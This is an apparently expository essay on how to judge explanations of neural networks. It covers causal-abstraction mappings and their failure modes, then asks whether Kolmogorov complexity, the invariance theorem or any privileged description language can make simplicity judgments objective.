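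A mapping can make this circuit appear to implement the natural algorithm. Let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. If both pairs match, all four values are 1. Now suppose we change B₁ to 0 and keep B₂ at 1. Translated back to the circuit, D₁ becomes 0, and D₂ must also become 0 because B₂ = 1 means that they are equal. The output copies D₂, so it is 0, as the algorithm predicts. But the mapping, not the circuit, compared the new B₁ with B₂ when it calculated the new D₂.

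No linear mapping of D₁ and D₂ can do this. Changing B₁ from 1 to 0 must lower the answer if the second pair matches and raise it if the second pair doesn't. We can choose a source for the swap that differs from the original run only in D₁, and by the same amount in both cases. A linear mapping turns equal differences into equal changes, so it can't lower D₂ in one case and raise it in the other.

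### The theorem on unrestricted mappings

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with an unrestricted mapping, any network that solves a task can pass as any algorithm for that task. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that they could be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
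- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Since every input produces different activations, a mapping can identify the input from them and then calculate any variable the algorithm needs. A swap can produce a combination of variables that no single input produces. The mapping can translate this combination into any unused activations that make the network give the required answer, and infinitely many of these always remain. The mapping is in effect a lookup table for swaps, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as extreme overfitting. They show that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second assumption, if we ignore rounding. The theorem doesn't imply that anyone could learn such a mapping from data.

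Linear mappings may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but if we allow all mappings, the test no longer rules out any explanation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* describes this problem and finds no principled way to balance a mapping's complexity against its accuracy.

### Mappings for untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues also tried non-linear mappings of limited size. They used RevNets, neural networks that can run backwards, so that the mapping could translate variables back into activations.

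The first experiment used small MLPs trained on the pair-matching task, with lists of numbers as the objects. With linear mappings, the natural algorithm fitted much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, but it fitted almost perfectly in every layer when the mapping was a ten-layer RevNet. The most complex mappings even reached an IIA of over 80% on MLPs with random weights.

The language model experiments used the IOI task and an algorithm with one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters, reached an IIA of 100% with RevNets. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet gave it a nearly perfect IIA throughout training. With linear mappings, its IIA rose roughly in line with its accuracy on the task.

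The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, because they don't solve the task. The mapping had probably learned to solve the task itself, using the information about each sentence that random weights preserve. When Sutter and colleagues tested the mappings on names that weren't in the mappings' training data, the untrained model's IIA was low. The trained model still had a perfect IIA with a RevNet and a fairly high one with a linear mapping.

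RevNets don't fit every algorithm in practice. One algorithm for the pair-matching task copies the first object into a variable and does the rest in a single step. By the theorem, some mapping fits this algorithm, but its IIA stayed near 50%, about chance. A RevNet could fit 1,000 swaps for this algorithm almost perfectly, but not 1.28 million.

| Mapping | Algorithms it admits |
|---|---|
| Linear | Natural pair-matching algorithm, mainly in early layers of trained MLPs; IOI algorithm in trained models, approximately |
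| RevNet | Both of these, in trained networks and largely in untrained ones, but not the copying algorithm |
| Unrestricted | Every algorithm for the task that the network has room for, under the theorem's assumptions |

The mapping can also change which of two algorithms fits better. In another experiment, MLPs learned a task that depends on whether each of three pairs matches. If P, Q and R stand for "the first pair matches", "the second pair matches" and "the third pair matches", one algorithm computes "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", and a shorter one computes "Q and (P or R)". With linear mappings, the shorter algorithm had the higher IIA, especially in the MLPs' later layers. With one-layer RevNets as mappings, the longer algorithm fitted almost perfectly even when the RevNets were very narrow, but the shorter one never reached a perfect IIA in the MLPs' second layer. With ten-layer RevNets,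 both algorithms fitted almost perfectly.

### Spurious links in linear mappings

Linear mappings can also connect unrelated parts of a network. Suppose an activation p records whether an addition has a carry, but no later layer uses it. Another activation, q, shifts the answer up or down. A linear mapping can use the variables p and q − kp, where k is any number. If we copy in a new value of p and keep q − kp fixed, q changes by k times the change in p. The carry now appears to control the answer, although the link between them exists only in the mapping.

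In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues found such a link in Llama 3.1 8B. Rotations alone had failed to locate the carry variable, but the swaps worked well when the researchers added a two-dimensional linear transformation after the rotation. One direction in this two-dimensional space separated additions with a carry from those without, and a perpendicular direction shifted the answer by ten. Removing both directions from the network lowered its addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Backup components might have made up for the loss, but a mapping could also link the carry signal to shifts other than ten, which no method of addition would need. In Pythia-1b, the same kind of mapping made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, as if "the woman are" were correct English.

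### Charging for the mapping

The natural repair is to include the mapping in the complexity measure:

complexity = bits for the algorithm + μ × bits for the mapping,

where μ (mu) is the exchange rate between the two. *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* proposes a similar repair in philosophy. It treats an interpretation of a physical system as a pair of functions, one from the system's states to the states of an abstract machine and one from the machine's inputs to interventions on the system. It then ranks rival interpretations by Kolmogorov complexity.

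The mapping can easily account for most of the total complexity. A rotation of the 16 neurons in one layer of the pair-matching MLPs has 120 adjustable angles, which take 960 bits at 8 bits each, while the natural algorithm consists of three comparisons. The precision of the adjustable numbers matters as well as how many there are, because, as Abudy and colleagues point out for network weights, even a small number can hide information if it has many digits. The mapping in the theorem is an extreme case, storing the identity of a whole input in a single number.

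Suppose two explanations fit equally well. The first has a 20-bit algorithm and a 300-bit mapping, and the second has an 80-bit algorithm and a 200-bit mapping.

| μ | Short algorithm, long mapping | Long algorithm, short mapping | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | Short algorithm |
| 0.5 | 170 | 180 | Short algorithm |
| 1 | 320 | 280 | Long algorithm |

The totals are equal at μ = 0.6. Because both terms are in bits, μ = 1 is the right choice for someone who has to transmit a single explanation in full. But if one mapping serves for the explanations of four behaviours, only a quarter of the mapping's length counts towards each explanation, so μ = 0.25 and the short algorithm has the lower total. Someone who wants to study the algorithm and leave the translation to a computer might set μ close to 0.

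Two researchers who agree on μ can still select different explanations. If one stores the mapping's numbers at 16 bits instead of 8, the mapping's length doubles, which has the same effect as doubling μ. At μ = 0.5, this changes the selection from the short algorithm to the long one.

Counting the mapping's length as part of an explanation's complexity works well against lookup tables, which are very long, but it would hardly have helped with the carry variable in Llama. The mapping that passed contains at most four more numbers than a rotation, which adds at most 32 bits at 8 bits per number. An ablation was much more informative than the mapping's length, because it showed that the network can add without the two directions.

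Some researchers restrict the mapping instead of penalizing its complexity. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) fixes the mapping in advance, so training cannot adapt it to the algorithm. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) allows only linear mappings, arguing that success with a non-linear one is weaker evidence. A restriction removes the need to choose μ, but researchers then have to justify it. Similar arguments arose over probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations. Sutter and colleagues report that researchers never settled how complex a probe should be. Other work, such as *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026), examines the tests of causal abstraction themselves.

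### Does every system run every program?

Philosophers discussed this problem long before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping is allowed, an ordinary physical object runs practically any program. For example, we could label the states a rock passes through in a minute with the successive states of a word processor. This is called the triviality argument, because it would make it trivial to say that a brain computes something. David Chalmers replied that to run a program, a system must have parts that correspond to parts of the program and have the same causal relations, including in situations that never arise.

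Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise. But the theorem on unrestricted mappings shows that neural networks can meet it for every algorithm that solves their task, which Geiger and colleagues see as an even stronger triviality argument. They are inclined to accept that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the mapping lets us control the network's output in the way the algorithm predicts, but they deny that every implementation is a good explanation.

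They argue that a good explanation should also help to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child can do the pair-matching task with shapes and faces. If the child uses the natural algorithm, we would expect success with arrows that point up or down as well, whereas a lookup table for shapes and faces gives us no basis for a prediction about arrows. The experiment with new names supports this argument, because the mapping for the untrained model failed on them. But new inputs of the same kind may not be a hard enough test, since the spurious carry mapping worked on additions that were not in its training data.

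Geiger and colleagues also suggest why simpler algorithms might make better explanations. Researchers tend to propose simple, compact and general algorithms, and a system that learns to generalise well may follow similar principles. A simple algorithm that fits imperfectly might therefore predict more than a complicated one that reproduces every error. This hypothesis about learning is reasonable, but it can guide the choice of algorithm only if something else limits the mapping. Otherwise, the shortest algorithm for a task would fit every network that meets the theorem's assumptions, whatever the network had learned. Geiger and colleagues expect the right limits to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

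## Does the invariance theorem make complexity objective?

Every description length so far depends on a code that somebody chose, and a different code could select a different explanation. Kolmogorov complexity instead uses the length of the shortest description that a particular computer could decode, whether that description lists edges, lists nodes or uses a code nobody has thought of yet. The choice of computer still matters, but the invariance theorem limits how much. How useful that limit is for selecting explanations depends on how tight it is.

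### The shortest program

In this theory, a machine is any computable procedure that turns strings of 0s and 1s into other strings. If machine U turns p into x, then p is a program for x. The Kolmogorov complexity of x on U is the length of its shortest program:

K_U(x) = min {length of p : U(p) = x}.

To measure a mechanistic explanation, a researcher would write its algorithm and mapping as one string x.

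A string of 10,000 ones has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. Grünwald and Vitányi point out in *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2008) that the digits of π also have low complexity, although they look random. But most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened by more than ten bits.

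A machine U is universal if it can imitate every other machine, meaning that for every machine V there is a fixed string v such that U(vp) = V(p) for all programs p. The string v is an interpreter that lets U run programs written for V. Programming languages such as Java and LISP are universal in this sense, given unlimited memory.

### The theorem and its proof

The invariance theorem states that for any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most c for every string x. The proof is short:

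1. Let p be a shortest program for x on V. Its length is K_V(x).
2. Since U is universal, it has an interpreter v for V, so U(vp) = V(p) = x.
3. So vp is a program for x on U, and K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + length of v.
4. Exchanging the machines gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + length of u, where u is an interpreter for U on V.

Neither interpreter depends on x, so the longer of the two lengths can serve as c.

Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the invariance theorem separately. Solomonoff described it in technical reports in the early 1960s and in a 1964 paper, as part of a theory of prediction. Kolmogorov published it in 1965. According to Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, Chaitin's first paper on program length didn't contain the theorem, but his second did. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic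 information theory*, dates the second paper to 1969 and writes that many people regard the theorem as the birth of the field.

The theorem settles part of the dispute over codes. A universal machine can run a decoder for edge lists or one for node lists, so a circuit's complexity is at most the length of its shorter list plus the length of that list's decoder. A fixed constant hardly matters for very long strings. But Grünwald and Vitányi call the theory "inherently asymptotic", meaning that it applies to strings of growing length. They consider a statement that a particular string has a complexity of so many bits "not very meaningful".

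### When a ranking survives a change of machine

Suppose explanation a is simpler than explanation b on machine U, and let g = K_U(b) − K_U(a) be the gap. Let c₁ and c₂ be constants such that, for all x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c₁ and K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c₂.

On machine V, a can be at most c₂ bits longer than on U, and b can be at most c₁ bits shorter. So

K_V(b) − K_V(a) ≥ g − (c₁ + c₂).

If g is greater than c₁ + c₂, a must also be simpler on V. Otherwise, the theorem doesn't determine which explanation is simpler on V.

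The constants are the lengths of interpreters, which some people have tried to make as short as possible. *Binary Lambda Calculus* presents a minimal programming language that Tromp designed to define Kolmogorov complexity concretely. An interpreter for the language can be written in the language itself in 232 bits. In a byte-based version, an interpreter for Brainfuck, a language with eight commands, takes 829 bits. Interpreters for Tromp's language are longer when written for ordinary computers. The one described in *LambdaLisp* takes 521 bytes, and Tromp's entry in the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs, takes 650 bytes.

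| Interpreter for | Written in | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Binary lambda calculus | Itself | 232 |
| Brainfuck | Binary lambda calculus (byte version) | 829 |
| Binary lambda calculus | x86-64 machine code | 4,168 |
| Binary lambda calculus | C | 5,200 |

Each length bounds only one of the two constants. For Brainfuck and binary lambda calculus, bounding the other constant requires a binary lambda calculus interpreter written in Brainfuck, which Tromp leaves as an exercise. Richer languages need much longer interpreters. *LambdaLisp*, a Lisp interpreter written as a single lambda calculus expression, fills 42 pages.

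Kolmogorov expected the complexities assigned by reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, which would be precise enough for measuring the complexity of *War and Peace*. Leonid Levin later argued that many uses require a constant of only tens of bits, because complexity often appears as an exponent. For example, an error of 20 bits changes a prior probability by a factor of about a million. Bauwens and colleagues roughly estimate the constants for practical languages at 10,000 to 100,000 bits, based on the size of interpreters on early home computers.

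The gaps between rival circuits are much smaller. Circuits S and T, with 10 and 14 components, differ by about 14 bits in the code that names a circuit's components. Even the two nearly separate IOI sheaves differ by only about 600 bits in the edge-listing code. If these were differences in Kolmogorov complexity, the theorem would not guarantee that either ranking stays the same between any two languages in the table.

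Merely combining the two parts of an explanation can introduce an error of this size. Tromp proves that on his machine

K(x, y) ≤ K(x) + K(y | x*) + 657,

where K(y | x*) is the length of the shortest program for y when the machine also receives a shortest program for x. If x is an algorithm and y its mapping, adding their separate lengths could understate the length of the whole explanation by up to 657 bits. In the invented example of a short algorithm with a long mapping, the rival explanations had totals of 320 and 280 bits.

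*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) defends the theory by arguing that the constant is reasonably small for natural machines. A few thousand bits may be small when predicting a long sequence. The constants are also worst-case bounds. Suppose a and b take 200 and 240 bits on U, and V needs an extra 1,000 bits for each because it has no short way to define an attention head. The order stays the same, although c₂ is at least 1,000. Languages that nobody designed with these two explanations in mind may well typically preserve the order, but the theorem doesn't imply this, so it has to be shown for each pair of explanations.

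### A machine for any ranking

For any finite list of explanations that are not extremely simple, we can build a universal machine that ranks them in whatever order we like. Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the explanations in the desired order, and let U be any universal machine. Define a new machine V by two rules:

- If a program starts with 0, V removes the 0 and runs the rest on U, so V(0p) = U(p).
- If a program consists of i ones followed by a 0, for any i from 1 to n, V prints xᵢ. So V(10) = x₁, V(110) = x₂ and V(1110) = x₃.

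V is universal because, after reading a 0, it can do everything U can do. The codeword for xᵢ has i + 1 bits, and describing xᵢ through U takes K_U(xᵢ) + 1 bits. If every explanation on the list has a complexity of at least n on U, the codeword is never longer than the description through U, so K_V(xᵢ) = i + 1. V then ranks the explanations in the order we wanted. The complexity of every other string is one bit higher on V than on U, so the two machines rank those strings in the same order.

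The condition is easy to meet. Rearranging the 20 IOI sheaves requires each to have a complexity of at least 20 bits on U, and only about a million strings have lower complexity.

The construction is consistent with the invariance theorem. Suppose the shortest programs for a and b on U are 200 and 300 bits long, and V gives b the codeword 10 and a the codeword 110. Then c₂ is 1, but c₁ must be at least 298, because b takes 300 bits on U and only 2 on V. An interpreter for V on U has to contain the two explanations, or programs that print them. The theorem gives one constant that works for all strings once the two machines are fixed. Someone who compares two explanations of a network has fixed the strings but not the machines, and no constant works for all machines.

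The definition of a universal machine allows V, though nobody would propose it in good faith. A stricter definition wouldn't help much. Kolmogorov required only that a machine's complexities exceed those of any other machine by at most a constant, while Solomonoff required interpreters. Bauwens and colleagues prove that both requirements allow exactly the same complexity functions. If a machine meets Kolmogorov's requirement, we can choose a run of zeros long enough that no shortest program begins with it, and have a universal machine run whatever follows those zeros. The modified machine has interpreters and gives every string the same complexity as before.

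People also favour some explanations unintentionally. A language with a built-in command for multiplying matrices shortens the matrix explanation of the S₅ networks, just as a word for "chain" shortened circuit P. Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013), in *LT^2C^2*, encountered this problem when they wanted to measure the complexity of short sequences that people produced while trying to be random. They call the dependence on the machine a "fundamental problem" for short sequences, since any sequence has minimal complexity on some machine. They gave up universality and defined a small language with operations like printing and repeating. In this language, complexity is quick to compute, and the digits of π count as complex, as they would for most people.

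Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, used similar constructions against a proposed measure of intelligence. The measure averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, giving more weight to environments with shorter programs. One of their machines reads a string of m bits, then passes the rest of the program to an ordinary universal machine. The m bits scramble the agent's first m actions in every possible way, so all behaviour gets the same score if the agent lives only m steps. Other choices of weights can bring any computable strategy arbitrarily close to the highest possible score, or bring AIXI, the theoretical agent that the ordinary weights favour, close to the lowest. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective unless someone finds a natural machine, and they saw no prospect of a solution.

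### Comparing upper bounds

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, no program could compute K for every string. Suppose one could. A second program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above one million bits. This second program needs only the first program, a loop and the number one million, so it might be 10,000 bits long. The string it prints would then have a complexity of at most 10,000 bits, which is a contradiction. If the first program is longer than a million bits, a larger number leads to the same contradiction, because writing down a number takes far fewer bits than its value.

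We can estimate K from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one so far that has printed x. This estimate eventually reaches the true value, but we can't generally tell when, because a shorter program that is still running might print x later. Lower bounds are even harder to obtain. Bauwens and colleagues note that any algorithm for proving lower bounds on complexity has a limit that its bounds never exceed, however complex the strings are.

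To be certain that one object is simpler than another, we would need an upper bound on the first object's complexity that is below a lower bound on the second's. In practice, researchers compare two upper bounds, which can have the opposite order from the true values. Tromp gives a 55-bit program that prints 65,536 ones, while the standard compression programs gzip and bzip2 need 344 and 352 bits for the same output. Suppose a patternless string compressed to 300 bits with gzip but had no description under 100 bits. Ranking by gzip size would make it simpler than the row of ones, although it is more complex. A complete description must also include the program that decompresses the file.

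Grünwald and Vitányi report that many compressors come close to K for most strings in the set of interest, and that practical methods such as MDL partly rely on this. Hutter warns that the accuracy of such approximations is hard to assess and that most of the theorems no longer hold for them. Both can be right, since a compressor that comes close to K for most strings can still put a particular pair of explanations in the wrong order.

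Hand-made codes can be even further from K. The SAE for GPT-2 small that Ayonrinde and colleagues studied needs 1,405 bits per token to describe the model's activations. But a program can compute the activations by storing the text and the weights and running the model. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights. At 32 bits per weight and 15.6 bits per token of text, the program is about 8.7 billion bits long for 300 million tokens, or 29 bits per token. The Kolmogorov complexity of the activations is therefore at most about 2% of the SAE's description length.

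This short description is the complete network again, which nobody wants as an explanation. The complete network is even simpler when measured by conditional complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints an explanation when the machine already has the network as an input. On Tromp's machine, the program that copies its input is only four bits long. So even with K, we still have to decide which explanations are admissible.

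### Running time

K also doesn't depend on how long a program runs. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, argue that it is therefore not an adequate basis for a theory of efficient learning. A common alternative is time-bounded complexity, which *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) defines as the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. This measure is computable because some program only slightly longer than x prints it almost immediately, so we need to try only finitely many programs for t steps each. But for a string of 300 bits, there can be about 2³⁰⁰ programs to try. Goldberg and colleagues describe how the search for efficient methods relates to open questions about the security of cryptography.

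Time limits also weaken the invariance theorem, because an interpreter makes programs slower as well as longer. According to *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022), a program that took t steps may take longer by a factor proportional to log t on a well-designed universal machine. Other changes of machine can slow programs more. According to *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), switching from a machine with several memory tapes to one with a single tape can square the number of steps.

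The condition for preserving a ranking therefore changes. Write K_U(x; t) for the complexity of x on U with a limit of t steps. Suppose V needs s steps to imitate t steps of U, and U needs r steps to imitate s steps of V. Then

K_V(b; s) − K_V(a; s) ≥ K_U(b; r) − K_U(a; t) − (c₁ + c₂).

For a to stay simpler, b must be more complex by more than c₁ + c₂, even when b's programs may run for r steps and a's for only t. If t is a million and each imitation multiplies the running time by that time's base-2 logarithm, r is about 485 million. The difference in length might therefore disappear just because b's programs can run nearly 500 times as long.

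Levin proposed a measure that needs no time limit, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt(x) = min {length of p + log₂(running time of p) : U(p) = x}.

Running for a million steps adds about 20 bits to a program's length. If a change of machine squares the running time, the addition is about 40 bits, so the difference between the two machines grows with the running time instead of staying constant.

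This measure also gives running time very little weight. The 950-bit interpretation string for an S₅ network made verification about three times as fast, which saves only log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If we apply the same formula to the verifiers and assume that their programs are otherwise equally long, brute force still scores more than 900 bits lower. Even the theoretical 120-fold speed-up would save only 6.9 bits. Anyone who wants fast proofs has to give running time more weight, and the theory doesn't determine how much more.

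Some other useful properties of K fail under time limits. Without a limit, describing an algorithm and then its mapping takes about as many bits as describing them in the reverse order. Goldberg and colleagues report that this symmetry does not hold in general for time-bounded versions of K, so the order can affect the total number of bits.

### Do different machines agree in the end?

Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity have another reply to the choice of machine, based on Solomonoff's theory of prediction. The theory gives each sequence of data a prior probability by adding up 2^(−length) over the shortest programs that produce it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) illustrates how this prior depends on the machine. After a row of zeros, a prior based on an ordinary language predicts another zero, but a prior based on a strange language, in which "zeros first, then ones" is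 a basic operation, may predict a one.

The reply is that such differences disappear as data accumulate. Because complexities on two universal machines differ by at most c bits, the probability under each prior is at least a fixed fraction of the probability under the other, so anything possible under one is possible under the other. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that the predictions of two such priors eventually become as close as we like, except on a set of sequences that has probability zero under both. Neth points out that this does not help in the short run, but he grants the reply for the sake of argument.

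These priors are also uncomputable, so their defenders recommend computable approximations, such as one that stops searching for short programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that this undermines the first reply. He uses a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable prior, one can build a sequence one bit at a time by always choosing the bit that is less likely under the prior, or 0 in a tie. The sequence is computable, but the prior never assigns the next bit a probability above ½, so it assigns the infinite sequence a probability of zero.

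The same sequence may also be possible under a second computable prior, in which case the theorem no longer guarantees that the two priors will agree. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showed that at least one of the priors then gives positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same data. This can happen with two approximations based on the same machine, for instance if two teams stop searching at different times.

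Defenders can therefore either keep guaranteed convergence and accept a theory that nobody can use, or use computable approximations and lose the guarantee. They could restore agreement by allowing only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but this would exclude some computable patterns before they see any data. Neth also considers the reply that the uncomputable prior is what one really believes and the approximations are only tools for calculating with it, but he doubts that a physical agent can hold such a prior.

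The dilemma affects interpreters less directly, because they usually compare a finite list of explanations. If two researchers give every explanation on the list some positive probability, neither rules out what the other considers possible, so convergence is again guaranteed, but only for their predictions.

### More data about one network

What would it mean to collect more data about a single trained network? The most obvious answer is to run it on more prompts. When complexity serves as a prior, the odds of explanation a against explanation b are

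2^(K(b) − K(a)) × (probability a gives to the data) / (probability b gives to the data).

If a and b predict the same output for every prompt, the second factor is always 1. Suppose a is 30 bits simpler on one machine and b is 20 bits simpler on the other. The researcher using the first machine favours a by about a billion to one, and the researcher using the second favours b by about a million to one. Both predict every output equally well, so more prompts won't change either figure. Small networks like those for XOR and S₅ have so few possible prompts that the researchers could test them all and still disagree.

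If the explanations predict different outputs, enough prompts can outweigh the prior. When a fits worse than b by 0.01 bits per prompt, 3,000 prompts cancel a's 30-bit advantage in simplicity. With more prompts, the researchers come to agree because the complexity measure no longer matters. But as with AIC and BIC, the complete network is eventually selected over any inaccurate circuit.

Data from interventions can distinguish explanations that agree on every prompt. But several explanations may pass every permitted intervention, as in the XOR networks, and their relative odds are then still those set by the choice of machine.

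A researcher could also train more networks on the same task and measure how often each explanation fits. Frequencies like the 55% of S₅ networks that fitted the ρ-set explanation could replace the universal prior with a measured one, which would be an improvement. But they are evidence about the training process, and they give only a probability for any particular network. Training a large language model a hundred times would also be extremely expensive.

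The invariance theorem suggests a fourth possibility, which is to explain more of the network. Suppose one general scheme for describing mechanisms saves ten bits per behaviour compared with another. For a single behaviour, the choice of machine can easily reverse the schemes' ranking. For 10,000 behaviours, the scheme saves 100,000 bits, about as much as the highest estimate for the length of a practical interpreter. If the savings were in true complexity and not only in upper bounds, a machine that reversed the ranking would need interpreters with a total length of at least 100,000 bits.

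## Is any description language privileged?

The invariance theorem guarantees that two machines will rank a pair of explanations the same way only when the explanations' complexities differ by more than the combined length of two interpreters. There might still be a good reason to prefer one machine, or one set of basic terms, to all others. Philosophers of science looked for such a reason long before anyone studied the inner workings of neural networks, and their best-known example concerns emeralds.

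### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman called an object "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But they disagree about emeralds that nobody examines before that date. Scorzato explains in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that Goodman was asking why we treat only one of the two statements as a reasonable conjecture, not for proof that future emeralds will be green.

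Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which words a language starts with. In English, the definition of "grue" needs a date, because it applies to things that are green if observed before that date and blue otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", a word for things that are blue if observed before the date and green otherwise, would need a date to define "green".

| Basic terms | "All emeralds are green" | "All emeralds are grue" |
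|---|---|---|
| Green, blue | Green | Green if observed before the date, otherwise blue |
| Grue, bleen | Grue if observed before the date, otherwise bleen | Grue |

Grue and green can each be defined from the other in the same way. If "late" means "not observed before the date" and blue is the only alternative to green, then grue is "green XOR late". XORing with "late" a second time cancels the first, so green is "grue XOR late". Nothing in the two formulas shows which term is basic.

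The pair-matching task has nearly the same structure. The natural algorithm uses B₁ and B₂, which record whether each pair matches, and the rival circuit uses D₁, which equals B₁, and D₂, which is the final answer. Either set of variables can be taken as basic and the other defined from it, since D₂ is "B₁ equals B₂" and B₂ is "D₁ equals D₂". A mineralogist has to wait for a future date, but an interpreter can run the network on a new kind of input today. Even so, this can't distinguish explanations that agree on every input and, with a suitable mapping, on every swap.

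More generally, Scorzato describes how we can combine all the assumptions of a theory into one invented symbol Ξ, so that the whole theory becomes the single hypothesis Ξ = 0. Counting kinds of things instead of hypotheses doesn't avoid this problem, because we can also define one kind that includes all the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* notes that such counts depend on how we divide the world into kinds, for example on whether we count a new arrangement of known particles as a new kind of particle. Circuit researchers have the same problem when they decide what counts as one component.

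Numerical data don't avoid the problem. Harman (1988), in *The Simplest Hypothesis*, gives four data points at which Y is always twice X, for X = 1, 3, 4 and 9. The formula Y = 2X fits them, but so does

Y = 2X + (X − 1)(X − 3)(X − 4)(X − 9),

which predicts −22 instead of 10 at X = 5. Harman shows that a newly defined operator, "$", can make a contrived curve as short to write as the natural one.

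Even without invented words, there are several ordinary kinds of simplicity. McAllister's *The Simplicity of Theories* compares Copernicus's circles with Kepler's ellipses. A circle takes half as many parameters as an ellipse, but Copernicus needed more curves per planet to reach the same accuracy. According to McAllister, Priest's *Gruesome Simplicity* (1976) argues that there are many conceivable kinds of simplicity and no objective grounds for appealing to any one of them, and suggests that people tend to judge the most familiar construction the simplest.

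Akaike's correction for overfitting is an exception because it doesn't depend on the description language. It corrects for the extra fit gained by adjusting a family of curves to a sample, and that gain depends on which curves are in the family, however their equations are written. But circuits with frozen weights have no such extra fit to correct.

### A natural universal machine

Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which gives shorter programs more weight, is supposed to make Occam's razor precise. But it has a free parameter, the choice of universal machine. Does this make complexity subjective, or have we just not found the right machine?

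One argument for a privileged machine is that some machines are plainly contrived. Müller, in *Defining Algorithmic Probability or Complexity in a Machine-Independent Way is Impossible*, starts with a natural machine, U_nice, and a string s of a million coin tosses. Given a random program, U_nice prints s with probability about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine, U_bad, prints s if its program is 0, and if the program starts with 1, it runs the rest on U_nice. Given a random program, U_bad prints s with probability more than ½. Both machines are universal, but U_bad can imitate U_nice with one extra bit, whereas U_nice needs about a million bits to imitate U_bad, because the imitation has to contain s.

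Müller hoped to turn this difference into a weight for each machine. The method is a random walk among universal machines:

1. Start with any universal machine and feed it one random bit.
2. A machine that has already read a bit behaves like some other machine. Move to that machine.
3. If only one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine, always choose that bit.
4. Repeat, and give each machine a weight equal to the share of steps the walk spends there in the long run.

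Machines that are hard to imitate should get little weight. If a simplified walk had only two machines, and moved from U_bad to U_nice with probability ½ and back with probability 2^(−1,000,000), U_nice would get 2^999,999 times as much weight as U_bad. We could then use these weights to average a string's probability over all machines, and get a complexity that isn't tied to any particular machine.

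Müller proved that the walk on the set of all universal machines gives no such weights. The proof constructs an endless sequence of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, in which M₁ reads one bit, M₂ reads two bits and M₃ reads three. If all the bits a machine reads are zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise it turns into the next machine in the sequence. A walk that starts at M₁ therefore stays in the sequence forever with probability

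½ × ¾ × ⅞ × … ≈ 0.289.

The walk therefore never returns to M₁ in about 29% of cases. Because every universal machine can reach every other, the probability that the walk is at any particular machine falls to zero in the long run, so there are no long-run weights on the machines that add up to 1. Müller compares the sequence to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself.

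A second proof gives a more general reason. If we rename the outputs of all machines by any computable rule, such as swapping every 0 and 1, the machines simulate each other exactly as before, so a machine and its renamed version must have equal weight. Since there are infinitely many renamings, infinitely many machines would have the same weight, which is impossible if the weights are positive and add up to 1.

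Some smaller sets of machines do have well-defined weights. A finite set in which every machine can imitate every other is a trivial example, as long as the walk doesn't move in a fixed cycle. But renaming the outputs of every machine in such a set produces another equally suitable set, which may give the strings different weights.

Müller concludes that every other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail too. The theorems cover only the random walk, so Müller supports this broader claim with an argument about renaming. To measure the complexity of a gas, we have to write its state as a string, and we could list the particles' positions before or after their velocities. We also have to write an explanation of a network as a string, whether we list the network's edges or its nodes. The argument is convincing against any method that treats all encodings alike, but facts about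 networks, or about the people who study them, might still give us a reason to prefer some encodings.

### Does good prediction justify short programs?

In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) puts Solomonoff's theory in the context of earlier philosophical attempts at a universal method of prediction, and argues that it does not by itself justify Occam's razor. Someone could accept that the machine is a free choice and still argue that the theory supports the razor. On this argument, favouring short programs seems to be a good policy because the theory favours them and predicts well in the long run whenever a computable process generates the data.

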